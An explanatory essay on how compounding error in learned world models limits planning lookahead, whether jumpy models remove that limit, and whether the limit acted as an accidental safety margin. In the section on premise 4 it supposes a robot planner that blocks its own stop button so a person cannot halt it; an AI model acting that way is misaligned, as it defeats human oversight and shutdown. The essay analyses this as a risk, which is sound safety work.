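# Compounding prediction error as an accidental limit on planning, and whether temporal jumps remove it

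## Planning with a learned model, and the argument to be tested

In model-based planning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program simulates several courses of action and takes the one whose simulated outcome looks best. For some problems, such as chess, programmers can write an exact simulator from the rules. For most physical tasks they can't, so the agent learns an approximate simulator, or world model, from recordings of earlier behaviour. Learned models make small errors, which usually grow as the simulation runs further into the future. Researchers have built "jumpy" models, which predict a state many moments ahead in a single step, largely to limit this growth.

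If growing prediction errors have limited planning agents to short-term plans, they may also have kept those agents from pursuing harmful long-term plans. Better jumpy models would then remove a protection that nobody designed. This safety concern is hard to assess because it combines a well-documented technical claim with a safety claim that has much less evidence.

### A robot, a cup and a barrier

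Suppose a robot arm must fetch a cup from behind a low barrier on a table. The barrier blocks the direct path, so the gripper has to rise, pass over it, come down, close on the cup and carry it back over.

The *state* is a description of the whole situation at one moment: the position of each joint, of the cup and of the barrier. An *action* is one command to the motors, such as a small movement upwards. The arm carries out one action per *environment step*, the smallest unit of time in which it acts. In the simulated robot that Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2023) used at DeepMind for *Leveraging Jumpy Models for Planning and Fast Learning in Robotic Domains*, a state was a list of 86 numbers and an action a list of 5. Suppose, purely for illustration, that fetching the cup takes 60 environment steps. (A real robot gets camera images and joint readings, not the state itself. Many recent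 systems compress these into a shorter list of numbers, a *latent state*, and make their predictions there. The example ignores this complication.)

A *one-step model* takes the present state and an action and predicts the state one environment step later. To look further ahead, the planner feeds the prediction back in:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\hat f(s_t,a_t),\qquad \hat s_{t+2}=\hat f(\hat s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),\qquad \hat s_{t+3}=\hat f(\hat s_{t+2},a_{t+2}),\ \dots$$

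Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $\hat f$ is the learned model, and a hat marks a prediction. The chain of simulated states is a *rollout*. Only the first prediction starts from a state the robot observed. Every later prediction starts from a state that is already slightly wrong, which causes *compounding error*. If the model puts the gripper one millimetre too high at each step, and the errors add up, the simulated gripper is three centimetres too high after 30 steps. The real gripper then hits the barrier that the simulated one clears. Errors can also grow much faster, for instance once the gripper touches the cup and a millimetre's difference determines whether the cup tips over.

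*Lookahead* is the number of environment steps the agent simulates when choosing an action. Suppose the planner scores each rollout by the gripper's final distance from the cup, with shorter distances scoring better. With a lookahead of 10, every rollout ends before the gripper is over the barrier. Raising the arm moves the gripper away from the cup and lowers the score, so the best-scoring plan pushes the gripper against the near side of the barrier. With a lookahead long enough to include the descent on the far side, the best-scoring plan goes over the barrier.

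Robots fail in roughly this way. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta, New York University and other institutions, describes pick-and-place tasks in which a real robot arm must move away from its goal before reaching it. An existing planner without jumps failed every such trial. The paper attributes this failure to the search getting stuck on greedy shortcuts, even at modest horizons, and treats compounding error as a separate problem of long tasks. So a robot pushing against a barrier is not enough to show that its model's errors have compounded.

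### Replanning, discounting and value

Planners of this kind rarely carry out a whole plan. The usual procedure is *model predictive control*, and for the robot it runs as follows:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Propose many candidate sequences of actions.
3. Roll each sequence through the model and score the states it leads to.
4. Carry out the first action (or first few) of the best sequence.
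5. Observe the new state, throw the rest of the plan away and start again.

Zhang and colleagues used a simple version in which the planner drew 1,000 candidate plans at random and kept the best. Replanning is important to the safety argument because each new observation removes the error that built up in the last rollout. Compounding error therefore limits how far ahead any one plan reaches but not how long the robot acts, so a robot with a lookahead of 10 can keep working all day.

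It is also a different thing from how far ahead the robot's *objective* reaches. Designers usually express a task as a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step, and they weight later rewards less by means of a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The quantity that the agent tries to maximise is then

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r(S_{k+1})\right],$$

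the expected sum of all future rewards when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows a fixed rule of behaviour, its *policy*, from then on. One can read $\gamma$ as the chance that the process continues for another step, which gives it an average lifetime of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps: 10 steps for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 steps for $\gamma=0.99$. If the robot earns its only reward when the cup arrives at step 60, that reward counts for about 0.55 of its face value with $\gamma=0.99$ and for about 0.002 with $\gamma=0.9$. In the second case the cup is barely worth fetching, however good the model.

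A one-step model has trouble covering the horizons that designers routinely ask for. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023) gives the arithmetic: with a discount factor of 0.99, a rollout needs 299 steps to cover 95% of the weight that the objective puts on the future. Hardly anyone runs rollouts of that length with a learned one-step model. Instead the agent learns a *value function* $\hat V$, an estimate of all the reward still to come from a given state, and the planner adds it at the end of a short rollout of $H$ steps:

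$$\text{score}=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{k}\,r(\hat s_{t+k+1})+\gamma^{H}\,\hat V(\hat s_{t+H}).$$

Suppose the value function has learned from past experience that raising the gripper usually leads to fetching the cup. The robot with a lookahead of 10 will then raise its arm, even though none of its rollouts reach the cup. So a short lookahead does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, and a safety argument based on lookahead has to account for this.

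### Jumpy models

A *jumpy model* takes the current state and a description of what the robot will do next, and predicts the state many environment steps ahead in a single application. If each jump spans 10 steps, the planner can cover the 60 steps of the fetch by applying the model 6 times instead of 60.

The idea predates the current concern with error. It comes from *options*, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) set out in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a policy that the agent follows for a period of time and treats as a single action, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. Two years earlier, Precup and Sutton had objected in *Multi-time Models for Temporally Abstract Planning* that one-step models cannot represent common-sense, higher-level actions. This objection was about what a model can represent, so it would apply even if the model's predictions were perfect.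 People don't plan a trip to lunch as a series of muscle movements, and a perfect model of those movements wouldn't change that.

Error has become the main complaint in the recent literature. Zhang and colleagues write that the accumulation of error in chained one-step predictions "limits the effective planning horizon in most existing methods", and they expect jumpy models to alleviate the problem. They say planners with one-step models typically look fewer than 10 steps ahead, partly to save computation and partly to avoid large compounding errors. Their model jumps 10 environment steps at a time, and in the episode they show in detail, the planner chained three jumps to look 30 steps ahead.

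*Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) calls the same difficulty a "curse of horizon" and proposes to avoid it by predicting future states directly. Its sequel, *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026), has the more ambitious aim of planning sequences of policies that have already been trained. Compounding errors make it hard to estimate where such a sequence would lead. The paper places its method in the line of work that began with options, and the method amounts to planning over options that each end after a random number of steps.

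As of September 2026, the motive had not changed. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) opens by observing that planners built on latent states often do poorly on long tasks, even when their short-term predictions are accurate, because errors accumulate over the rollout. It pairs a model for fine movements with a second model that plans over longer spans.

### The argument

With these pieces in place, the safety worry becomes an argument with four premises.

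1. The errors of a one-step model compound along a rollout.
2. This has limited how far ahead agents plan, and nobody intended the limit.
3. Jumpy models remove the limit.
4. The short reach of planning gave some safety.

*Conclusion:* progress on jumpy models erodes a safety margin.

A *safety margin* here is the distance between a system's ability and the level at which a given harm becomes possible. The builders of jumpy models assert most of the technical half of the argument (premises 1 to 3) in some form. Premise 4 and the conclusion are inferences from their technical work, not claims they make themselves.

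Premise 1 is the least controversial. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives compounding error as a reason many practical methods keep their rollouts short. Whether the errors grow, and how fast, depends on the system that the model describes.

The causal claim in Premise 2 is that compounding error keeps lookahead short, but there may be other causes. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so a planner can run out of computation well before its model becomes useless. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* lists this growth alongside compounding error as a cause of failure on long tasks, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites a finding that limited search can remain the bottleneck even when the model is strong. *Beyond a single latent space* suggests another cause: distances between high-dimensional latent states tend to become similar,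 which makes it hard to identify the states nearer the goal. If search is what limits lookahead, a perfect one-step model would barely extend it.

The limit is accidental only in the sense that engineers don't intend it as a protection. When they set a planner's lookahead to 10, they do so deliberately, to make the robot work and keep the computation manageable, but they don't test whether that number protects anyone. When a better model comes along, nobody will defend the limit, and anyone who can get the robot to fetch more cups by raising the lookahead from 10 to 30 will do so.

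The word "remove" in premise 3 is stronger than what the builders claim. Zhang and colleagues speak of alleviating the problem, and *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* says of one important family of jumpy models that compounding over the horizon "cannot be eliminated entirely", because part of the error moves from planning time to training time. The argument does not depend on full removal, however, since jumps need only extend the useful lookahead far enough to bring some harmful plan within reach for the margin to erode.

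The remaining premise, premise 4, matters most to the argument. Suppose a person can halt the robot arm with a stop button, and one possible plan begins by sliding a box in front of the button. The plan pays off only much later, say after 200 steps, when the person would otherwise have stopped the arm before it delivered the cup. A planner that simulates 10 steps never reaches the payoff, so its scores give the plan no advantage. A planner that simulates 200 steps might find it, provided that the model also predicts the person's behaviour and the objective still counts rewards that far away. The short lookahead protects the person in this example, but a value function that had learned from past episodes to favour a blocked button could remove that protection without any change in lookahead.

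Engineers who write about the safety of learned models, however, generally treat prediction error as a danger. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that a planner optimises inside its model and so searches for the model's mistakes. The result can be a policy that is "optimal in imagination yet infeasible or unsafe in the environment". The robot whose model places its gripper three centimetres too high will hit the barrier, or a hand resting on it. Farebrother and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "margin of safety" to mean more long-range accuracy than their planner strictly needs, whereas Premise 4 uses a similar phrase for long-range *inaccuracy*. Both uses can be right, since an error that spoils a harmful long plan may also cause a collision, but anyone who wants to count compounding error as a protection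 has to weigh the collisions against it.

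## How errors compound and shorten useful lookahead

How quickly a rollout goes wrong depends on how large a new error the model makes at each step and how much it magnifies existing errors. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes compounding error as the interplay of the two. From the second step onwards, the model's input may even be a state that cannot occur in the real environment, such as a gripper halfway inside the barrier, and no training data covers what happens next.

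### A bound on the error

Let $f$ be the true dynamics and $\hat f$ the learned one-step model, and suppose that the world is deterministic. Run the same actions through both from the same starting state, and let $d_h$ be the distance between the simulated state and the real one after $h$ steps. Two assumptions are enough to bound $d_h$:

- From any state that the robot really reaches, one prediction misses by at most $e$.
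- If two states lie a distance $d$ apart, the model's predictions from them lie at most $L d$ apart. Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. Here it is simply the largest factor by which one step of the model can stretch a difference.

Now compare the two futures one step later. Adding and subtracting the prediction that the model would have made from the real state gives

$$d_{h+1}=\lVert \hat f(\hat s_h,a_h)-f(s_h,a_h)\rVert\le \underbrace{\lVert \hat f(\hat s_h,a_h)-\hat f(s_h,a_h)\rVert}_{\text{old error, stretched}}+\underbrace{\lVert \hat f(s_h,a_h)-f(s_h,a_h)\rVert}_{\text{new error}}\le L\,d_h+e.$$

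The rollout starts from an observed state, so $d_0=0$. Then $d_1\le e$, $d_2\le e+Le$, $d_3\le e+Le+L^2e$, and after $H$ steps

$$d_H\le e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}\qquad(L\neq 1).$$

Asadi, Misra and Littman published a bound of this form in 2018, in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

If $L=1$, the sum is $eH$ and the error grows linearly, as with the robot in the earlier example, whose model places the gripper a millimetre too high at every step. If $L$ is below 1, old errors shrink as new ones are added, and the total never exceeds $e/(1-L)$, however long the rollout. This happens with a heavily damped joint that settles at its commanded angle. If $L$ is above 1, the oldest errors dominate and the bound grows exponentially, as it would for a model of a tall cup starting to tip.

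Take $e=0.01$, and suppose that a plan stops being useful once the error passes 1.0. (If the unit is ten centimetres, the model misses by a millimetre per step and the planner can tolerate ten centimetres.)

| Stretch per step, $L$ | Bound after 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps | Bound reaches 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.093 | 0.099 | never |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | after 100 steps |
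| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 11.6 | after about 25 steps |

The useful lookahead in the last row responds very little to a better model. Solving the bound for the number of steps at which it reaches a tolerance $\tau$ gives

$$H=\frac{\ln\!\big(1+(L-1)\,\tau/e\big)}{\ln L}.$$

Cutting the one-step error tenfold, to 0.001, moves this point only from about 25 steps to about 48. With $L=1$, the same improvement moves it from 100 steps to 1,000. For the safety argument, this means that a limit from compounding error could outlast much ordinary progress in one-step prediction when small differences grow. If they don't grow, that progress extends the limit quickly, and jumpy models are hardly needed to extend it.

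These figures are upper bounds rather than measurements. $L$ is the largest factor by which any action can stretch the distance between any two states, so a single kind of collision can make it enormous even if most rollouts never come near one. The derivation also adds up the errors as if they all pointed the same way. With $L=1$ and errors in independent random directions, the typical total after 100 steps is closer to 0.1 than 1.0, because most of the errors cancel. The bound also doesn't account for the size of the room. For $L=1.1$ it is about 138 metres after 100 steps, far beyond the reach of an arm bolted to a table.

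The calculation can also be too optimistic in practice. Engineers usually know a model's average error on held-out data, but $e$ has to cover the worst case, and a planner's search may well favor inputs where the model's error is largest.

Measured error can grow much more slowly than in the exponential case. *HaM-World* (2026), a paper from Xi'an Jiaotong University and three other universities, describes a one-step latent model with a built-in bias towards conserving a learned "energy". The researchers ran it for up to 20 steps without new observations on four simulated control tasks. On one of them, in which a robot finger spins an object, the squared error rose from 0.72 after 3 steps to 11.55 after 20. The square root of that error, which is in the same units as the bound, grew about fourfold while the number of steps grew almost sevenfold. On the other three tasks it grew about threefold,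 so over this range the error grew less than in proportion to the number of steps.

TD-MPC2, an established planner that the researchers ran for comparison, had an almost flat error curve on the finger task, rising from 3.48 after 3 steps to 3.90 after 20. But slow error growth is not enough to make a long rollout useful. *HaM-World* argues that models without suitable constraints tend to contract, so that distinct simulated states drift together until the planner cannot tell them apart. A model with $L$ below 1 stops errors from growing, but it can do so by erasing the differences between good and bad plans. The flat curve does not prove that TD-MPC2 has this defect. Each model's error is measured in its own latent coordinates, so the shapes of the curves are easier to compare than their heights.

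### From wrong states to short plans

Prediction errors harm planning only when they change which plan scores highest, even if every score is wrong. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the chosen plan is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one available, because in the worst case the planner overrates the chosen plan by $\varepsilon$ and underrates the best plan by $\varepsilon$.

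*HaM-World* tests this link by comparing its model with TD-MPC2 in 600 situations. In each one, both models received the same starting state and the same 64 candidate plans. The *HaM-World* model had lower rollout error over the first few steps, and it ranked the best plan first in 33% of cases, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2 and under 2% expected by chance. The models also differ in many other ways, so this result supports the link but doesn't prove it.

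Score errors grow faster with rollout length than state errors do, because a plan's score adds up rewards from the whole rollout and an early mistake distorts the reward of every later state. In the bound that Asadi and colleagues prove for the value of an $H$-step rollout, the model's error at step $h$ is multiplied by $H-h$. These weights add up to $H(H-1)/2$, which is 45 for a 10-step rollout and 1,225 for a 50-step one. If the model's error is the same size at every step, the bound on the score error is therefore about 27 times as large for a rollout five times as long.

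A planner that picks the highest-scoring of many plans is likely to pick one whose score is too high, a problem known as *model exploitation*. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good in reality, and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and follow a bell curve. The chosen plan's score will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. Longer rollouts widen the spread of these errors, so this overestimate grows with the length of the plans.

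A longer lookahead also lets the robot see past the barrier. Performance therefore usually improves with lookahead up to a point, then declines as prediction errors compound. A designer who tries several settings and keeps the best one will therefore choose a short lookahead, which is the mechanism premise 2 depends on.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) formalized the trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. When the model is estimated from data, planning over a shorter horizon than the task calls for can produce a policy that does better in the real environment, whereas with an exact model it cannot improve the policy. They shorten the horizon by having the agent plan with a discount factor $\gamma$ smaller than the task's own, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which they use to judge the agent.

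Their bound applies to an environment with finitely many states and actions and with known rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The agent estimates the dynamics from $n$ observed outcomes of each action in each state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value that it loses compared with the best possible policy is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}}_{\text{cost of short sight}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}}_{\text{cost of trusting the model}}.$$

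The loss from planning over a shorter horizon is zero when the agent uses the task's own discount factor. The loss from relying on an imperfect model shrinks as data accumulate and rises with $\gamma$. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of dynamics. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the dynamics hardly affect the choice and few policies could be optimal. With a longer horizon, more policies could be optimal, which makes it easier to overfit chance patterns in the data.

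The formula becomes easier to read in terms of average horizons. Write $x=1/(1-\gamma)$ for the planning horizon, $X=1/(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})$ for the task's horizon, and $c$ for the square root, and treat $c$ as fixed for a given amount of data (this ignores the growth of $|\Pi_\gamma|$). The bound is then

$$R_{\max}\,\big(X-x+2c\,x^2\big),$$

which is smallest at $x=1/(4c)$, or at $x=X$ if that comes sooner. For a task with a horizon of 100 steps and $c=0.01$, the best planning horizon is 25 steps. Since $c$ falls with the square root of $n$, four times as much data raises it to 50 steps and sixteen times as much data raises it to the full 100. The bound is too loose for anyone to set a robot's horizon by it: in the 25-step case it allows a loss of 87.5 when the largest possible value is 100. The direction is the useful part. The best horizon lengthens as the model improves, and more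 data will do this without any change in the kind of model.

By 2019, researchers were building the trade-off into their algorithms. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner and colleagues started many short rollouts, some only one step long, from states the agent had actually visited, instead of a few long ones from the start of an episode. The agent used these rollouts as extra data to train its policy, so it relied on the model only close to real observations.

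In the same year, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the length vary from place to place. Their starting point was that engineers had to tune rollout length separately for each task, and that shorter rollouts usually did better where the environment was hard to model. Their agent learns an estimate $\hat{\mathcal E}(s,h)$ of the model error that an $h$-step rollout from state $s$ would accumulate. It then averages the value estimates from rollouts of different lengths, giving length $h$ a weight proportional to

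$$\exp\!\big(-\hat{\mathcal E}(s,h)/\tau\big),$$

where $\tau$ is now a setting that controls how sharply the weights favour low error. In a demonstration maze with four rooms, the model was exact in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. With rollouts of a fixed length, learning diverged. The adaptive agent used long rollouts where the model was good and short ones where it was bad, and it learned better than either the fixed-length method or an agent with no model.

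These methods use rollouts to train a policy, not to choose the next action as the cup-fetching robot does, but they show how closely horizon and error are linked. In the scheme of Xiao and colleagues, the designer sets only a maximum rollout length. As the model improves, longer rollouts automatically get more weight, so an accidental limit of this kind can loosen without anyone deciding to change it. With a perfect model, every length up to the maximum counts equally.

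### What happens when a planner looks further

*HaM-World* also directly tests longer lookahead. It keeps the trained models fixed and varies only the number of steps the planner simulates, which is usually 6. One environment step here means one action, which the simulator holds for two or four of its own time ticks. The table gives the return, the total reward per episode, on tasks that involve swinging up a pole on a cart, running, spinning an object and reaching for a target.

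| Task | Return at lookahead 6 | Best lookahead (return) | Return at lookahead 20 | Change from 6 to 20 | Squared rollout error at step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 (63.6) | 61.7 | +4.8% | 7.30 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 (196.2) | 168.1 | −8.8% | 9.45 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 (254.0) | 36.0 | −85.8% | 11.55 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 (150.6) | 126.0 | −16.3% | 14.05 |

The best lookahead was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance was worse than at the usual setting on three of the four tasks, and each decision took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. *HaM-World* explains this pattern as a trade-off between foresight and accuracy, which the theory predicts. Given these results, a designer would be right to choose a short lookahead.

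Rollout error does not fully explain the lost return, however. The reaching task had the largest error at step 20 and lost 16% of its return, while the finger task had a smaller error and lost 86%. Errors on different tasks are not strictly comparable, but a gap that size suggests that something else contributed. One possibility is that the model was trained on sequences only 8 steps long, much shorter than the 20-step rollouts. Another is that the value function at the end of the rollout was applied to states that had drifted further from real ones.

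Limited search is probably the most important alternative explanation for the fall in return. The planner proposed 128 action sequences, kept the best 16, proposed more sequences similar to those, and repeated this six times. It used the same number of proposals at every lookahead length. A 20-step plan contains more than three times as many choices as a 6-step plan, so 128 proposals cover the possibilities far more thinly. The return could therefore have fallen even with a perfect model.

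The search grows steeply as plans get longer, which was already raised as an objection to premise 2. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million different sequences of 10 actions and about a trillion sequences of 20. A computer a thousand times faster, trying every sequence, would gain only five more steps. Practical planners sample sequences instead of trying them all, and they use what they have learned to guide the sampling, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each action is a list of 5 numbers, as for the simulated robot arm of Zhang and colleagues, a 10-step plan has 50 numbers and a 60-step plan has 300. Even chess programs, which have an exact simulator, can't search to the end of the game from most positions.

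So designers had a reason to keep horizons short even without model error. Jiang and colleagues begin by observing that people commonly shorten horizons to save computation. In a companion paper, *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) assume an accurate model and ask which features of the rewards and the dynamics keep the loss from a short horizon small.

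In simulated tasks, researchers could separate the two causes by repeating the *HaM-World* test with the exact simulator in place of the learned model, keeping the number of proposals the same. Any remaining decline at long lookahead would be due to search or the value function. They could also keep the learned model and increase the number of proposals to see how much of the lost return came back. Without such a comparison, the *HaM-World* result shows that this planner works best with a short lookahead, but not how much of that is due to compounding error.

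The difference matters for the safety argument because a limit due to search could remain after prediction errors were eliminated, though faster computers and better search methods would overcome it too.

### When a more accurate model plans worse

In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) found a case in which a model with a smaller one-step error did not support longer plans, contrary to what the theory so far suggests. Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt a latent world model called LeWorldModel and tested it on its simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms joined by a door. Each prediction spans five environment steps, and the planner chained five predictions to look ahead 25 steps. It carried out the whole plan before making a new one.

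Singh compared three trained versions on the same 50 episodes. The goal in each episode was a recorded agent's position either 25 or 100 environment steps after the start. The error column gives each model's error on a single prediction, relative to a baseline that predicts no movement.

| Version | Error of one prediction | Success, goal 25 steps ahead | Goal 100 steps ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps ahead, 150 steps allowed |
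|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original authors' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | none | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, the more accurate models did better, as expected. For far goals, the least accurate model did best by a wide margin, and its lead grew with more time. The two accurate models overshot. With 50 steps allowed, they finished on average 117 and 123 units from the goal, in an arena about 192 units across, while random actions finished 111 units away. Singh suggests that an accurate model may produce sharper differences between scores and so push the planner towards extreme actions, but has not tested this.

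There are several reasons to be cautious about the reversal. Singh trained the early and corrected versions only once each, and the early version, the least accurate of the three, also predicted from one past frame while the other two used three. The far goals were unusual too. They all came from episodes in which the recorded agent ran out of time, and that agent reached its own target in only 91 of the 6,056 episodes long enough to use. Results of this kind can also depend on the version tested. In a carefully designed comparison from the same paper, one version reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than goals behind the wall, but the difference disappeared when Singh tested the corrected version. The far-goal reversal has somewhat better support because it also appears in the originally released model.

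A goal 100 steps away also lies far outside a 25-step lookahead. No rollout could normally reach it, so the planner had to choose between partial plans by how close their end states seemed to the goal. The failure may therefore have more to do with how the planner scores unfinished plans than with errors compounding in the rollout. It does not contradict the bound, which covers only how far a simulated state can stray, while good planning also depends on the search and the scoring.

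Given this result, a fall in one-step error, though easy to measure, is not a reliable sign that agents can plan further ahead. On Singh's task, the most accurate of the three models was the best planner for goals 25 steps away but a poor one for goals 100 steps away. To find out whether an agent's useful lookahead has grown, researchers have to test it at the distance in question.

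## What a limit on lookahead does and does not bound

Compounding error can make long rollouts useless and still leave an agent pursuing distant outcomes. Premise 2 holds that the error has limited how far ahead agents plan, and "how far ahead" can mean three things. One is lookahead, the length of the agent's simulated plans. Another is the objective horizon, the span over which later rewards still count. The third is the reach of the agent's behaviour: how distant an outcome it can bring about by making one short plan after another. The cup-fetching robot could have a lookahead of 10 steps, an objective with an average horizon of 100, and a reach of at least 60 if it succeeds in fetching the cup. Of these, compounding error along a rollout directly affects only lookahead. (The task lengths that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports for language-model agents measure something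 else again: how long skilled people need for the tasks that an agent completes about half the time.)

### Three agents and a delayed payoff

Suppose an action costs 1 unit of reward now and brings in 10 units after 50 steps, while doing nothing costs and earns nothing.

Agent A simulates 10 steps and counts nothing beyond them. Every rollout that includes the action scores −1, so A never takes it. A perfect model wouldn't change this unless somebody also raised the lookahead.

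Agent B simulates the same 10 steps but adds a learned value function at the end, with a discount factor of 0.99. After 50 steps the payoff keeps $0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$ of its weight. If the value function is accurate, the action scores

$$-1+0.99^{50}\times 10\approx 5,$$

and B takes it. The rollout covers the first 10 steps, and the value function stands in for the other 40.

Agent C has no model, so it simulates nothing. It follows a policy that its designers trained on the same long-run reward. Episodes that included the action earned more reward overall, so training made the action more likely.

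Only A fails to account for the payoff. A and B have the same lookahead and C has none, so an agent's lookahead isn't enough to predict whether it will act for the sake of something 50 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the payoff would be worth only about 0.05, and none of the three agents would act for it. For B and C, the effective limit is the objective horizon, which designers set directly.

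B's value function can learn about the payoff without a 50-step rollout. In the usual method, temporal-difference learning, the agent adjusts its estimate for one state towards the reward that follows plus its estimate for the next state. The payoff first raises the estimate for the state just before it, then the one before that, and so on back to the original action. Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020) point out in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* that value functions therefore aren't tied to any finite prediction horizon. Errors still accumulate, since each state's estimate inherits mistakes from the next state's, but this happens during training and doesn't force the agent to stop at step 10.

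B and C do depend on experience. If nothing like the reward occurred in training, B's value function is unlikely to predict it and C's policy is unlikely to favour the action that leads to it. An agent that could simulate all 50 steps accurately might still find it. Value functions are also tied to the reward they were trained on. Janner and colleagues note that they mix knowledge of how the world works with knowledge of what earns reward, which makes them harder to reuse for a new task. A short lookahead can therefore keep B from working out a long plan unlike anything in its past, but not from repeating one that has worked before.

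The difficulty with new tasks is only partial. In *Temporal Difference Models*, Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018) trained value functions that take a goal and a number of steps as inputs and estimate how close the agent would get to that goal in that time. Such a function can assess a goal the designers never singled out in training, without rolling a model forward step by step.

### Where real agents fit

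TD-MPC2, the planner that *HaM-World* used for comparison, is a clear case of agent B. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) uses a 3-step lookahead on all 104 of its simulated control tasks. On one large group of these tasks the discount factor was 0.99, so if rewards arrive evenly, the three simulated steps carry about 3% of the objective's weight and the value function supplies the other 97%. Hansen and colleagues include the value function because, they say, a planner without it finds plans that are only locally optimal in time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s, which suggests that a 3-step lookahead does not confine an agent to 3-step behaviour.

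DreamerV3 resembles agent C when it acts. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained its policy using a learned model, and the agent then chose actions from that policy without lookahead. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this "background planning", as opposed to planning at the moment of decision. DreamerV3's imagined rollouts are 16 steps long, but its discount factor of 0.997 gives an average horizon of about 333 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond step 16. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a staged curriculum. They describe this task as having sparse rewards and a long horizon.

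The game-playing program MuZero combines search with a learned value function. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero's model on sequences of only 5 steps. Each simulation in the search adds one state to a tree of possible futures, and the value function estimates the reward that will follow from that state. In board games MuZero applies no discount, so a win at the end of the game counts in full on the first move.

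The MuZero results also show that the effect of model error varies between tasks. In Go, MuZero's learned model did as well as an exact simulator with up to 10 seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as much as in training, so model error did not limit its play over that range. On Atari video games, the benefit of extra search levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest model inaccuracy as a possible reason. But MuZero also played the Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its trained policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned much of what search could add by the end of training.

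The planners most similar to Agent A work towards an image of the goal and have no value function. They score a plan by how close its last simulated state is to the goal, usually in latent space. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one such planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, for robot arms. Singh tested another, the planner for LeWorldModel, on the two-room task.

| Design | Lookahead when it acts | Objective horizon | What covers the time after the lookahead | Nearest agent |
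|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, at discount 0.99 | 3 steps | 100 steps on average | Value function | B |
| MuZero, Atari | Varies with the search | About 333 steps on average | Value function | B |
| MuZero, board games | Varies with the search | End of the game | Value function | B |
| DreamerV3 | None | About 333 steps on average | Trained policy | C |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 1 step | End of the current plan | Nothing | A |
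| LeWorldModel planner | 25 steps | End of the current plan | Nothing | A |

### How far replanning carries a short-sighted agent

Even a planner in the last two rows can reach distant goals. Suppose the robot's table has no barrier and the cup is 60 steps away. With a lookahead of 10, no rollout reaches the cup, but the best plan ends 10 steps nearer to it. The robot carries out the start of that plan, observes again, and finds a plan that ends nearer still. By repeating this, it reaches the cup without simulating the whole trip. With the barrier in place, every useful plan first moves the gripper away from the cup, so the robot stays where it is.

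V-JEPA 2-AC worked with a lookahead of a single step because, its designers explain, the tasks they considered were "relatively greedy". For picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere, they gave the planner two intermediate pictures as well as the final one: the hand holding the cup, and the cup near its destination. The planner aimed at the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the last for 4. Its lookahead stayed at 1 throughout an 18-step task, since people had already broken the detour into pieces that it could approach directly. (With only the final picture, the same kind of planner failed every pick-and-place trial in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*.)

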